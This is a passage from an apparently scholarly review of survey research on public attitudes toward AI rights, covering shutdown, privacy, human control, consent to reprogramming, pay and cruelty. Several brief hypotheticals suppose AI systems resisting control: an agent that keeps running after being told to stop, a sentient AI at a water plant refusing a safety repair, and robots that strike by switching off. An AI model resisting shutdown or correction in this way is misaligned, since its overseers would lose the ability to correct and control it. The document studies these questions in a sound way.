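Answers about termination were much more closely related to answers about voting and property than to answers about energy. Respondents seem to have thought of electricity more as fuel, which an owner can supply without having to keep the machine, than as food for a being with a life of its own. If they had thought of it as food, we would expect them to have treated energy and continued existence as similar.

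People who oppose a right to life for AI systems may still care how those systems are shut down. The same respondents leaned slightly toward protecting AI systems from cruelty. Many people similarly think that farmers may kill their animals but shouldn't torment them.

These answers date from 2020 and 2021, when few people had let an AI system work on a computer task by itself for hours. Asking whether to grant robots a right to life also differs from asking what to do about an AI agent that tries to keep running after someone tells it to stop, because that agent is already using a power nobody gave it. A respondent could feel sorry for the agent, or could see its resistance as the best reason to make sure people can shut it down.

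### Whose privacy

Respondents objected less to privacy for AI systems than to a right to life. In the survey by Lima and colleagues, privacy averaged -0.58, the fourth most favorable result of the 11 rights. The average was -0.41 after participants had read the cards.

Lima and colleagues meant the question as a provocation. Europe's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), promotes transparency, and they wondered what would happen if an AI system could treat its own workings as private information. If a bank's AI program had a right to privacy and turned down a loan, the bank might refuse on the program's behalf to tell the applicant why. Such a right could therefore disadvantage the people an AI makes decisions about.

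Lima and colleagues considered the negative average consistent with the GDPR, which they describe as requiring complete transparency of systems. That overstates the law, which mainly governs how organizations handle people's personal data. It is also unclear whether respondents were thinking about transparency. One version of the statement was "Robots should have the right to privacy", which didn't mention what users would lose.

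A robot's privacy is easy to confuse with the privacy of the people around it. For example, a care robot's memory might contain a family's arguments and a list of the medicines an elderly relative takes. One respondent might support the robot's right to privacy to keep strangers from reading its memory, while another might oppose it so that the family can check what the robot has recorded. They would give opposite answers even though both want to protect the family.

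Polls about AI and privacy are far more often about people's own data than about an AI's privacy. They cover, for example, whether companies collect too much personal data or use it to train AI models. Someone can worry a lot about this and have no opinion on whether a robot is entitled to keep information private, so high concern in these polls can't be used to predict support for an AI's privacy or opposition to it.

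*Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* grouped the right to "store and process data they collect" with other technical rights, such as those to updates and energy. Support for this right doesn't measure support for a robot's privacy. Someone may be happy for a robot vacuum to keep the map of the living room it needs to do its job, but still want to decide who else can see the map.

The RRR statement on "internal mental states and processing" is closer to the conflict that interested Lima and colleagues, because it is about people looking inside the machine. But it combines two things that a respondent might want to judge separately. She might think that a robot's feelings, if it has any, should be private, and still expect a technician to examine its processing after it gives the old man the wrong pills. Whether she sees looking inside a robot as more like scanning a patient's brain, which requires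 permission, or like reading the fault codes in a car depends largely on whether she believes that the robot has a mind.

Privacy for AI systems would also make them harder to control. Engineers who can't examine a system have trouble telling whether to update it or switch it off.

### Human control and the AI's consent

Pauketat and colleagues conclude from the 2023 supplement that people support human control of AI. The supplement's most direct statement was "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans." This covers all AI systems, and "subservient" is a strong word, so a person who only wants humans to be able to shut AI down might hesitate to agree.

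Other results from the supplement touch on control but don't measure support for it in this sense. For example, 57.2 percent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, but this is a prediction, and someone who badly wants humans to stay in control and fears that they won't would disagree with it. Government regulation that slows down AI development had 71.0 percent support, but that question concerns what companies may build, not what an AI system may decide once it exists.

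People can want humans to control AI and still think it is wrong to re-program a sentient AI without its consent. An employer can tell an accountant what to work on and can fire her, but can't have her brain altered so that she enjoys overtime. Someone who thinks of AI systems as employees could similarly expect them to follow orders but object to anyone rewriting their minds.

The two opinions may also be about different kinds of AI. The statement about subservience includes the chatbots of 2023, while the 45.2 percent were judging the treatment of sentient AI. Only 18.8 percent of respondents in the main survey believed that any existing AI system was sentient, so many of those who objected to re-programming probably had future machines in mind. People also sometimes accept an act they consider wrong. For example, most people who think it wrong to break a promise would still break one to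 drive an injured stranger to the hospital.

The views conflict when an AI system refuses a change that people need for their safety. Suppose a sentient AI runs a city's water treatment plant, and it refuses to let the engineers repair a fault in its programming that could poison the supply. The engineers should go ahead if humans must always have the last word, but not if re-programming an AI without its consent is never acceptable. They could switch the AI off instead, but that would override its wishes about shutdown.

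No statement in the supplement, the RRR scale or the two lists of rights from 2020 and 2022 describes a case like this. Respondents rated control and consent separately, so they could agree with both without noticing any conflict.

In the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who saw AI as threatening, or wanted more caution in developing it, tended to be less concerned about how people treat AI systems. But agreement that AI should be subservient had no clear relationship with either the attitudes about risk or those about moral concern, which included the re-programming statement. This is some indirect evidence that people don't generally see human control and concern for AI as opposites, since those who wanted subservient AI should otherwise have been noticeably less concerned about its treatment.

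This is weak evidence on consent in particular. The measure of concern averaged answers to six statements, including ones about respect and torture, so the average could have hidden a negative relationship between subservience and consent. The same 1,099 people rated both the subservience and re-programming statements, and the Sentience Institute has published the data, so anyone could count how many agreed with both. However, they answered the re-programming questions after a series of questions about AI risks, which may have made them less sympathetic to AI systems.

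Even with such a count, researchers would have to describe the AI's refusal to learn what people would want the engineers at the water plant to do. They would also have to vary details such as how dangerous the fault is, whether the engineers can undo the change later, and whether the AI is sentient. If support for making the change despite the refusal rose steeply with the danger, that would suggest people think an AI's consent matters but can be outweighed. If support stayed low even when lives were at stake, many of the 45.2 percent would hold a much stricter view.

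Many respondents might prefer that nobody ever faces this choice. In the main 2023 survey, 61.5 percent supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI. Supporters can consistently say that a sentient AI's consent would matter and that humans should stay in control, because under the ban there would be no sentient AI at the water plant.

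## Choosing work, being paid and refusing work

In 2023, 47.9 percent of US adults with an opinion supported a global ban on using sentient AI for labor without its consent. Yet in 2020, Mechanical Turk users mostly opposed letting AI programs and robots choose their work or get paid for it. These results are compatible because the survey questions differed in several ways.

### Doing a job, choosing it and getting paid for it

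Suppose a hotel buys a robot that cleans rooms. People might disagree about whether a machine should do this job, since it could put a human cleaner out of work. They might also disagree about whether the robot may refuse to clean a filthy bathroom and whether the hotel should pay it. The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the others. A carriage horse doesn't choose its job or earn anything, a volunteer chooses her work but isn't paid, and a conscript is paid but can't refuse.

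Most polls about AI and jobs cover only whether machines should or will do the work. For example, researchers have asked the public how suitable robots are for various occupations in a US Department of Labor database. Someone who thinks robots would make good window cleaners may have no opinion on whether robots should earn wages.

The RRR scale offers some evidence that views on whether robots should be paid are distinct from views on their capabilities. Like the statements on control over programming, "Robots should be paid for the work that they do" fell into the scale's rights group, not its capabilities group.

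Worries about jobs could still affect answers about pay. If the hotel had to pay its robot as much as a human cleaner, the robot would lose much of its cost advantage. A cleaner might therefore support wages for robots to protect her own job, and a hotel owner might oppose them to save money, even if neither has a view on what the robot deserves.

### Opposition to choice and to pay

In the 2020 survey by Lima and colleagues, respondents opposed the right to choose an occupation (average -0.74) and the right to be paid (-0.80) about equally. After they read cards about who can hold legal rights, the order reversed, with pay averaging -0.51 and choice of occupation -0.54.

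Opposition to pay was milder than opposition to holding assets (-0.98), which is a little odd, because a robot that can't own money can't keep a wage. Perhaps some respondents had another kind of reward in mind. Lima and colleagues defined the right as one to some form of reward, such as a salary. The hotel could reward its robot with electricity or new parts, but most people probably wouldn't consider such upkeep wages.

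Lima and colleagues included the rights to choose an occupation and to be paid for it because people often compare robots to slaves, who had neither right. Respondents rated statements such as "Robots should receive payment for their work" without reading about this comparison, so many of them may have been thinking of a machine more like a dishwasher than a slave.

The researchers suggest that respondents opposed free choice of occupation because they pictured AI systems as specialized workers, such as a cleaning robot that can't become an accountant. That picture was reasonable in 2020, but a single language model can now translate a contract, write software and answer hotel guests' questions. If specialization was the reason, opposition should have weakened since then. Greater versatility would make little difference if people objected because they think machines should do what their owners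 want.

On pay, Lima and colleagues suggest that people see a machine as property that its owner has already paid for, and don't want to bear any extra cost. This makes sense for the hotel's robot but fits a chatbot less well, because many users pay a monthly fee to the company that runs it.

Another possibility is that people don't see what a machine would do with money, since it has no rent to pay or children to feed. Researchers could test this by telling some respondents that the robot has to buy its own repairs. Support for pay should then rise if people had thought the money would be useless to the robot, but much less if they were worried about the cost, because the hotel would still be paying for the robot twice.

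### Wages, free time and trade unions

*Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* has three items on work, all adapted from international human rights covenants. One covenant's right to work includes "the opportunity to gain his living by work he freely chooses". The researchers assumed that people will design robots to provide specific services, so they turned this into a right to "select and block services that it provides". This is narrower than a free choice of occupation, because a hotel's robot could agree to carry luggage and refuse to clean bathrooms but couldn't leave for a job at a museum.

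The other two are a right to "receive fair wages for the work they perform" and a right to "collectively pursue and protect robot interests", which the researchers adapted from the right to form trade unions.

All three belonged to a group of 13 social and political rights for which support averaged 3.47. They had loadings between 0.53 and 0.59, which means they followed the group's common pattern much less closely than voting did, so average support for fair wages could be well above or below 3.47.

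Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the group average doesn't show. The study divided them into three clusters. The most favorable, with 99 of the 437 people, averaged 5.31 for the social and political rights. The largest, with 245 people, averaged 3.34, and the remaining 93 people averaged 1.84. The researchers describe the most favorable cluster as the most willing to grant rights such as fair wages, so up to a quarter of this sample may have been fairly open to paying robots.

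The wording can be read in different ways. A respondent could agree that robots should receive fair wages while believing that a fair wage for a robot is nothing. A right to block services could sound like a safety feature, since companies already train chatbots to decline some requests, such as those for help making weapons. A hotel guest might be glad that the robot refuses to unlock her room for a stranger, but annoyed if it refuses to clean the room because it finds cleaning dull. The item covers both refusals, although the first is part of doing the job properly and the second puts the robot's own preferences ahead of the job.

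The RRR scale, which the HRI Scale Database reprints without averages, includes statements on pay, "the right to some free time" and trade unions for robots that work together. The statement on free time adds "for themselves", which suggests that a robot has something it would rather be doing. Without those words, time spent recharging would arguably count as free time.

The statement on unions describes something harder to picture. Human unions get much of their power from the threat of a strike, but the scale has no statement about choosing or refusing a job. The closest statement is about robots deciding when they get turned off, which would let them strike by switching themselves off. A union of software programs is even harder to picture. If a thousand copies of one program handle a hotel chain's bookings, they may all have the same goal and could all stop at once. Some people would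 see that as a labor dispute, and others as a dangerous computer failure.

### Labor without consent

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the 47.9 percent figure from the main 2023 AIMS survey. Support for the ban hadn't changed significantly since 2021, which was typical of the survey. Only nine of the 93 items and combined measures that the Sentience Institute compared changed significantly over those two years.

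The table compares this question with the one about choosing an occupation.

| | Lima and colleagues | Anthis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | AI programs or robots, sometimes described as fully autonomous | Sentient AI |
| Issue | Choosing an occupation freely | Working without consent |
| Proposal | A right for the AI system | A global ban on what people may do |
| Respondents | Mechanical Turk users, 2020 | Nationally representative sample of US adults, 2023 |
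| Result | Average of -0.74 from -2 to +2 | 47.9 percent support among those with an opinion |

The results also look further apart than they are because one is an average and the other a percentage. For example, the average would be -0.74 if 35 out of 100 people strongly disagreed, 30 somewhat disagreed, 15 took neither side, 14 somewhat agreed and 6 strongly agreed. Then 20 percent of all respondents would agree, or 24 percent of those who took a side. The real answers may have been distributed differently, but the difference between the two measures probably explains only a small part of the gap.

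Sentience probably explains more. In 2023, the share of respondents who objected to re-programming AI without its consent was about a third lower when the statement covered all AI systems, not just sentient ones. If sentience made a similar difference for labor, support for a ban covering every AI system would be, at a rough guess, 32 percent. People who think a cleaning robot feels nothing would plausibly see no reason to ask its permission.

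Consent does not separate the two questions as clearly as it seems to, because one version of the occupation statement, "No one can coerce AI programs to complete any work", is already about forced labor. Respondents were more favorable to this version than to the others (g of at least 0.36). However, some may have taken "can" literally and agreed because they believe that programs have no will and so cannot be coerced.

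Supporting a ban also commits people to less than supporting a right does. Many people would support a law against overworking carriage horses without thinking that horses should be free to choose their work. A ban on AI labor may also attract people who mainly want less competition for their jobs. The AIMS statement covers only sentient AI working without consent, but people with that motive might support almost any limit on AI labor.

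The choice of sample could also affect the results. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a nationally representative sample from late 2024 with people recruited through Prolific, another website for paid studies. A ban on developing sentient AI was supported by 66 percent of the representative sample and 57 percent of the Prolific sample. The effect on answers about labor could be larger or smaller, since Mechanical Turk is a different website and this was a different ban.

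Because all of these features changed together, we can't tell from the two surveys how much each one contributed. But one person could plausibly give both answers. She might think it silly to pay the hotel's robot or let it choose its job, and still think it wrong to force a machine that can suffer to scrub floors all night.

In the main 2023 survey, more respondents supported banning the development of sentience in AI (61.5 percent) than banning the use of sentient AI for labor without its consent. Some people who would rather not have sentient AI apparently don't mind it working without consent once it exists. They may want the development ban to protect humans, and so care less about how a sentient AI is treated at work.

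It is also unclear what would count as consent. A company might train a sentient AI to agree to every task, much as companies now train chatbots to be cheerful and helpful. If that agreement counted, the ban would hardly restrict the company. If it didn't, the ban might rule out nearly all work by sentient AI, because its makers will have shaped its preferences in some way. Supporters of the ban could have had either meaning of consent in mind.

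Working without consent is also different from working against one's will, because an AI that nobody has asked is working without consent even if it would have agreed. In a survey, 65 students at an American university were asked whether they agreed that it is immoral to compel a conscious AI to work "against its will", which implies that the AI objects. Thirty agreed (46 percent of all the students, or about 63 percent of those who took a side), 18 disagreed, and 17 were undecided or had no opinion.

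These answers are useful for comparing the statements with each other, but they can't show what the public thinks because the sample was small and made up of students, more than half of them liberal. Only 18 of the 65 thought it immoral to shut down a conscious AI that isn't hostile, and 33 disagreed. More objected to forcing an AI to work, perhaps because they pictured the work as unpleasant and the shutdown as painless.

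Respondents to the 2023 AIMS survey also rated how much they expected sentient AI to be exploited for its labor. The average was 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly above the midpoint. This doesn't show whether they would mind. The answers are also harder to interpret because "exploited" usually implies unfair treatment. Someone who regards even a sentient AI as a tool may expect it to work around the clock but give a low answer because they wouldn't call that exploitation.

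## Legal rights in general and protection from cruelty

Most Americans think it would be wrong to torture a sentient AI, but most don't want it to have legal rights. In the main AIMS survey of 2023, about 76 percent of respondents with an opinion said such torture is wrong, while 37.7 percent supported legal rights. The earlier answers on property, re-programming and work suggested a similar pattern. Broader questions about cruelty, welfare and rights show the size of this gap and suggest some reasons for it.

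### Protection without rights

The table shows Anthis and colleagues' results for ten statements about sentient AI. The "bill of rights" figure comes from the 2023 supplementary survey, and the others come from the main survey.

| Statement about sentient AI | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Torturing it is wrong | About 76% |
| It deserves to be treated with respect | 71.1% |
| Scientists should follow safeguards that protect its well-being | 65.2% |
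| Welfare standards should protect its well-being | 57.5% |
| I support campaigns against its exploitation | 55.8% |
| Governments and companies should fund research that protects it | 52.0% |
| It deserves to be included in the moral circle | 44.6% |
| A "bill of rights" should protect its well-being | 39.4% |
| It should have legal rights | 37.7% |
| I would consider joining a demonstration against its mistreatment | 35.6% |

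At least about a third of respondents must have thought that sentient AI deserves respect but rejected legal rights for it. This minimum assumes that everyone who supported legal rights also thought sentient AI deserves respect, and the share would be larger if some did not.

Agreeing that AI deserves respect doesn't commit anyone to much, though. Fewer people agreed that sentient AI belongs in the "moral circle", a philosophers' phrase for all the beings whose treatment matters for their own sake. Some respondents may not have known the phrase, but others may have respected AI as something dangerous, the way a carpenter respects a table saw.

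The word "rights" seems to reduce support by itself. The statements described both the welfare standards and the "bill of rights" as protecting the well-being of sentient AI, yet support for the "bill of rights" was 18 points lower. Different people answered the two questions, but the supplementary survey allows a fairer comparison. In that survey, 39.4 percent supported a "bill of rights" for sentient AI, and 42.9 percent supported welfare standards for all AI systems. People are usually more willing to protect an AI that can suffer, so the "bill of rights" should have received more support if respondents had cared only about its purpose. Americans may also associate the phrase with the first ten amendments to their Constitution, which cover matters such as free speech and trial by jury and have little to do with kind treatment.

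In a 2020 survey by Lima and colleagues, protection from cruelty was the only one of 11 rights with a positive average (+0.17), and respondents were less favorable when the statement called it a right. The researchers concluded that people don't accept cruelty toward AI systems but don't see a right as a reasonable remedy. Similarly, laws against cruelty to animals generally prohibit the cruelty without granting animals rights.

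Support for protection from cruelty was mild, with an average of +0.17, close to neutral, but this is one of the study's more dependable results. Lima and colleagues compared the Mechanical Turk users' answers with those of their smaller, more representative sample, and the two sets overlapped more for cruelty (0.881, where 1 is a perfect match) than for any other right.

Respondents can also understand "personhood" in a weaker sense than legal personhood. In the 2023 supplement, 67.9 percent agreed that if a large language model became able to suffer, we must avoid causing it unnecessary suffering. In the same scenario, 56.9 percent agreed that we must pay more attention to its welfare, and 50.4 percent that we must respect its personhood. The last figure is 11 points higher than support for the "bill of rights" in the same survey. Many respondents probably took respecting personhood to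 mean treating the model as someone rather than something, so it would be wrong to report that half of Americans support legal personhood for AI.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, distinguished protections from powers more carefully. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults, recruited through Prolific to match the population on several characteristics, and 582 AI researchers who had published in leading conferences or journals. Respondents imagined being confident that an AI system had subjective experience, meaning it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. They then rated how much they agreed that it should have various protections, rights and responsibilities. Each figure in the table is based on about 340 members of the public or 230 researchers.

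| An AI with subjective experience should... | Public: agree / disagree | AI researchers: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Have a responsibility to treat all other beings well | 85% / 6% | 81% / 8% |
| Be held accountable for its actions | 77% / 10% | 74% / 13% |
| Be cared for and protected as people treat their pets | 55% / 24% | 48% / 28% |
| Be respected and treated the same as other people | 49% / 33% | 43% / 37% |
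| Have "computing rights", such as updates and energy | 49% / 29% | 35% / 40% |
| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% / 28% | 57% / 19% |
| Be able to express some civil and political rights | 36% / 48% | 29% / 49% |
| Have autonomy in its programming, free of others' control | 33% / 51% | 29% / 57% |

These percentages are lower than the AIMS figures partly because they include people who took neither side or didn't know. Among members of the public who took a side, 63 percent supported legal protection from harm and 43 percent supported civil and political rights. This 20-point gap is almost the same as the gap between support for welfare standards and support for legal rights in AIMS. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so this is good evidence that the gap doesn't depend on the wording of one question.

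The AI researchers gave much the same ranking as the public. They were less willing than the public to grant computing rights, and this difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only about 6 percent of invited researchers took part, but the invitation didn't reveal that the survey was about subjective experience, so people with strong views on it had no special reason to sign up.

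In both groups, many more people thought an AI with feelings should treat others well than thought the law should protect it. This resembles the result of the experiment in which Americans wanted to punish machines but not let them own anything. Such treatment would be harsh for a human, but people may have been thinking of how much damage a powerful AI could do.

### Three reasons to object to cruelty

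When survey respondents agree that people shouldn't be cruel to robots, their agreement alone doesn't show what reason most of them have. Three people who see a teenager kick a delivery robot might all object, one because she feels sorry for the robot, another because he worries that the boy will treat his little brother the same way, and a third because the company has to pay for the repair.

The three passersby would disagree if the story changed. The first would have no reason to object if the robot couldn't feel anything, and the third would have none if the boy owned it. The second would still object in both cases, especially if the robot screamed.

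Surveys contain only parts of this test, such as the comparison between sentient AI and AI in general. In 2023, more people objected to torturing or physically damaging AI when the statement specified that it was sentient. This fits concern for the AI itself, because sentience doesn't change the cost of repairs. Worry about cruel habits could also explain some of the increase, since hurting something that suffers may take more cruelty. However, about 61 percent thought it wrong to torture AI systems even when the statement didn't mention sentience. Either many people have other reasons for objecting, or they imagined a victim in pain when they read the word "torture".

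Dreksler and colleagues measured concern for the AI itself more directly by asking whether society should protect the welfare of various groups "for their own sake". The public answered as follows.

| Group | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 91% | 3% |
| The environment | 91% | 4% |
| Business corporations and organizations | 49% | 29% |
| AI with subjective experience | 43% | 32% |
| AI without subjective experience | 22% | 53% |

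The share of respondents who wanted to protect AI for its own sake roughly doubled when they were asked to imagine an AI with subjective experience, but support was still far lower than for animals. Respondents may have found such an AI hard to imagine, or they may think an artificial being matters less than an animal with the same feelings.

Nearly half of respondents wanted to protect the welfare of corporations "for their own sake", though hardly anyone believes that a corporation has feelings, so the phrase should not be taken too literally. The survey defined protecting welfare as protecting a group's "rights, interests, and/or well-being", so people could have been thinking of jobs, pensions or fair treatment by the tax office. Some of the 43 percent may have had similarly indirect reasons for protecting AI.

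These surveys offer little evidence of how many people worry about cruel habits. Lima and colleagues included protection from cruelty with this worry in mind, but their respondents only rated the protection and gave no reasons. The researchers compare the result to the reaction to a viral video, inspired by a Boston Dynamics robot, in which people kick a robot. Thousands of viewers called the video abusive. They could have shared the concerns of any of the three passersby, though it is hard to believe that many were upset about the company's financial loss.

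The 2023 AIMS survey provides some indirect evidence about why people might want to protect AI from cruelty. Respondents rated how much moral concern they should show for 11 kinds of AI, from 1 (less) to 5 (more). Exact digital copies of human brains had the highest average, 3.43, just ahead of human-like companion robots at 3.34. AI video game characters had the lowest, 2.46. If people were mainly worried about practicing cruelty, we might expect game characters to rate high, because players routinely shoot them and parents have worried for decades about how this affects children. A copied brain might have no face or voice to show pain, so its high rating makes more sense if people care about the mind it might have.

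This evidence is suggestive at best, because the question was about concern for the AI itself. A parent who objects to violent games because of their effect on her son could still answer that she has no concern for the characters.

*Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* offers the property explanation. It could be true of some respondents, particularly since the survey asked about robots in general and most people picture a robot as something a person or company has bought.

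Concern for property doesn't work well as a general explanation of these attitudes. Most AIMS respondents agreed that it is wrong to damage sentient AI without its consent. If they were thinking of property, the owner's consent should have mattered instead. People also don't usually say that someone else's property, such as a neighbor's lawnmower, deserves respect. And anyone who objected only to property damage would not object to an owner torturing his own robot.

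Concern for the AI itself therefore seems to be part of the explanation, at least when people believe that the AI can feel. How much of the rest comes from worry about human behavior is unknown, because nobody has run the experiment with the teenager. The experiment would be more interesting with a kind of robot that Lima and colleagues mention, which manufacturers could build to show pain when people mistreat it even though it feels nothing. Someone who cares only about real suffering could ignore the display, but someone who worries about cruel habits should still want the mistreatment to stop.

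### Wanting to protect sentient AI and to prevent it

In the main 2023 survey, 61.5 percent of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI, and 71.1 percent thought that sentient AI deserves respect. At least about a third of respondents therefore held both views.

People can consistently support both a ban on developing sentient AI and protection from cruelty for any that exists. A vet may want to ban the breeding of flat-faced dogs out of concern for the dogs, which often struggle to breathe, and still do everything she can for the ones that come to her clinic. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued for a moratorium on similar grounds, to avoid creating artificial suffering. The AIMS definition of sentience mentioned suffering, so respondents could have reasoned this way too.

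Other supporters may want a ban to protect people. In the same survey, 74.7 percent agreed that AI may harm future generations, 70.4 percent that it may harm people in the United States, and 58.7 percent that it may harm them personally. A person could easily want a ban because of these fears and still respect sentient AI and oppose cruelty to it.

A good part of the support for banning sentient AI and related technologies probably comes from unease about advanced technology in general, because five very different bans all have between 60 and 70 percent support. In the main survey, 67.8 percent supported a ban on robot-human hybrids and 65.8 percent supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans, both slightly more than supported the ban on sentient AI. Concern about AI suffering can't be the main reason for opposing a human with a computer chip in her head. In the supplement, 62.9 percent wanted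 to ban artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans, and 64.4 percent wanted to ban data centers large enough to train such systems.

Comparing the two 2023 surveys suggests that fear for humans is the stronger motive. Support for banning sentient AI was 69.5 percent in the supplement, eight points higher than in the main survey. Anthis and colleagues say the difference could be due to chance, the supplement's slightly later date, or its additional questions about the risks of AI to people. If the risk questions caused the increase, reminding people of danger to humans persuaded a fair number of them to support a ban.

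In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59 percent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14 percent disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46 percent agreed and 25 percent disagreed. The connection is not obvious, since feelings don't necessarily make a system more capable, but people may assume that a machine with feelings would also have desires and grudges.

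Yet these respondents were much less supportive of a ban. Only 31 percent agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, while 41 percent disagreed. Among those who took a side, support was 43 percent, still well below the 57 percent that the AIMS question received from another Prolific sample later in 2024. The other statements in the survey may explain some of the remaining difference. Each respondent rated a random seven of 14 statements about governments, developers and risks, and many of these proposed milder measures, such as regulation, which may have made a ban seem less necessary. "Subjective experience" may also sound less alarming than "sentience", a word familiar from films about robots taking over.

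There was much more agreement on the milder measures. Among the public, 66 percent wanted governments to pass regulation now, and 85 percent wanted developers to put safeguards in place now against possible harms and risks. Among AI researchers, 68 percent supported safeguards, but they were split on immediate regulation and two-thirds opposed a government ban. The statement about safeguards didn't specify whether they would protect humans from AI or AI from humans. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which concern explains the support, so the 85 percent shouldn't be counted as support for AI welfare.

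### One attitude or several

The averages alone can't prove that people have one attitude toward protecting AI and another toward empowering it. People could differ only in how warmly they feel about AI. Moderate warmth might be enough to oppose cruelty, while only the very warm would support a right to own property. Similarly, nearly every student taking a math test can add 7 and 5 and few can solve a quadratic equation, but both questions measure the same ability.

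Factor analysis can help, because it doesn't depend on how popular each answer is. If people who oppose cruelty more strongly also object less to robots owning property, one attitude could explain both answers. If someone's view on cruelty doesn't help predict their view on property, there must be at least two attitudes.

*Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* divided the rights it studied into 13 social and political ones and six mostly technical ones, leaving out only the right to pursue happiness, which didn't fit clearly into either group. The two groups accounted for 64 percent of the variation in people's answers, and a third would have added less than 4 percent. Participants therefore seem to have had one view on whether robots should take part in society and a partly separate view on whether they should get what they need to function.

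This grouping doesn't quite match the distinction between power and protection. The right not to be abused may have ended up in the technical group because the questionnaire had so few similar items. Apart from abuse and the pursuit of happiness, hardly any of the 20 rights directly concerned how a robot feels, and a factor analysis can't find a "protection from suffering" group from only one or two questions about suffering.

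The six technical rights also tend to be popular. Answers to very popular items can correlate partly because they cluster at the same end of the scale. This could have helped to group protection from abuse with energy and updates, even if respondents had quite different reasons for supporting each.

In the 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 49 percent of the public supported computing rights, compared with reportedly about 80 percent for the technical rights in the earlier study. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The 2024 respondents were imagining an AI with experiences of its own, and they read about "computing rights" as a package. People may see a right to updates as ordinary maintenance for a machine, but as a demand if they think of the AI as someone.

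By contrast, Mays, Cummings and Katz found that all 19 statements about rights in the RRR scale belonged to a single factor. Respondents who were more favorable than others to a robot serving on a jury also tended to be more favorable to it joining a union or having free time. This suggests that people have one general attitude toward robot rights, though they may still support some of the 19 rights more than others.

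The two results can be reconciled if the RRR scale has few statements about a robot's basic needs, since there would then be few statements that could form a second group of rights. The RRR statements discussed in earlier sections, such as those on voting, suing and joining a union, mostly give robots powers, which also formed a single group in the 2022 study. Even the RRR statement on updates is about having a say in them rather than receiving them. The scale does have a separate factor for responsibilities, so someone who wants robots to be honest may or may not want them to have rights. This fits the enthusiasm for duties that Dreksler and colleagues found.

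An experiment gives better evidence that people treat protection from cruelty separately from other legal rights. After participants in the study by Lima and colleagues read cards about who can hold legal rights, their average support rose for the ten other rights but hardly moved for protection from cruelty (from +0.17 to +0.21, a change that could be due to chance). The researchers suggest that support for this protection was already positive and had little room to grow, but that can't be right because the scale goes up to +2. More likely, learning about companies and rivers with legal rights has no bearing on whether cruelty is acceptable. People seem to base their views on legal powers partly on what they think the law allows, but not their views on cruelty.

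On this evidence, people probably have a fairly unified attitude toward giving AI systems powers, and separate attitudes toward the duties of AI systems and cruelty toward them. The claim about powers has the most support, from two factor analyses that used different questions. Settling the claim about cruelty would require a questionnaire with as many questions about suffering as about power.

### Changes between 2021 and 2024

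Support for legal rights for sentient AI was 37.2 percent in late 2021 and 37.7 percent in the spring of 2023. In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine started a worldwide debate by claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection, and ChatGPT was released that November. Yet Anthis and colleagues found no significant change in responses to any of the individual statements about moral concern for AI, or in support for any of the policies to protect it.

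The summary of their paper nevertheless says that moral concern increased significantly. This refers to the average rating of the 11 kinds of AI, which rose between 2021 and 2023, as did each rating except the one for video game characters. Both findings can be true because an average of 11 ratings is less affected by chance than a single answer, so it can reveal a smaller change. People may also have come to feel more concern for particular kinds of AI, such as personal assistants, without concluding that the law should do anything for them.

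In the newest AIMS survey, Pauketat and colleagues questioned a representative sample of 1,099 adults in November and December 2024. The adults averaged 2.94 on an index of moral concern for AI, while the 11 ratings from 2023 average 2.95. The index probably combines the same 11 ratings, and if it does, the rise had stopped by the end of 2024.

Support for banning sentient AI changed more, rising from 57.7 percent in 2021 to 61.5 percent in the main 2023 survey and 66 percent in 2024. The increase from 2021 to 2023 was barely significant on its own, and it narrowly missed the cutoff once Anthis and colleagues adjusted for the number of questions they had compared. The increase over all three years was about eight points, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than four or five points between samples of this size. The two 2023 surveys also differed by eight points, which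 is a reason for caution because it shows how much answers to this question can change within a few months or when the surrounding questions differ. But the 2021 and 2024 figures both come from the main survey, so a real increase is the more likely explanation.

Even the lowest of these figures surprised people who study the subject. Before the 2021 survey, forecasters' median guess for support for the ban was 24.4 percent. The forecasters and the research team also underestimated how much moral concern people would express for sentient AI, although they predicted more accurately how threatened people would feel.

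Perceived threat grew along with support for the ban. The share who thought that AI may harm them personally rose from 50.7 percent in 2021 to 58.7 percent in 2023, and the shares who expected harm to the country and to future generations rose by five to six points. Support for legal rights stayed flat over the same period. If more people had wanted the ban for the sake of the AI, support for protecting AI might have risen too, so this is another sign that fear for humans was behind much of the change.

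Fieldwork for all of these surveys ended before 2025, and companies that build AI have since joined the debate about how to treat it. Dreksler and colleagues note that Anthropic has begun to assess the possible welfare of its own models, while Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". Many respondents in 2021 had probably never heard anyone they trusted take a position on the subject. People often follow public figures on questions they haven't thought about much, so opinion on AI rights could become more divided and less stable than it was between 2021 and 2023.

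## Who is willing to grant rights, and why

People who believe AI systems can think or feel are more willing to give them rights. These beliefs predict support better than age, politics or region. It is less clear that the beliefs come first, because people who already sympathize with robots may conclude for that reason that robots have feelings.

### Beliefs about AI minds

Fewer than one in five respondents to the main 2023 AIMS survey thought that some existing AI was sentient, and about two in five were unsure. Pauketat and colleagues asked the question again in late 2024, in their representative sample and their sample of 1,510 Prolific users. They also asked whether sentient AI is possible.

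| Belief and sample | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI exists: representative sample, 2023 | 18.8% | 42.2% | 39.0% |
| Sentient AI exists: representative sample, 2024 | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Sentient AI exists: Prolific users, 2024 | 11% | 64% | 25% |
| Sentient AI is possible: representative sample, 2024 | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Sentient AI is possible: Prolific users, 2024 | 41% | 25% | 34% |

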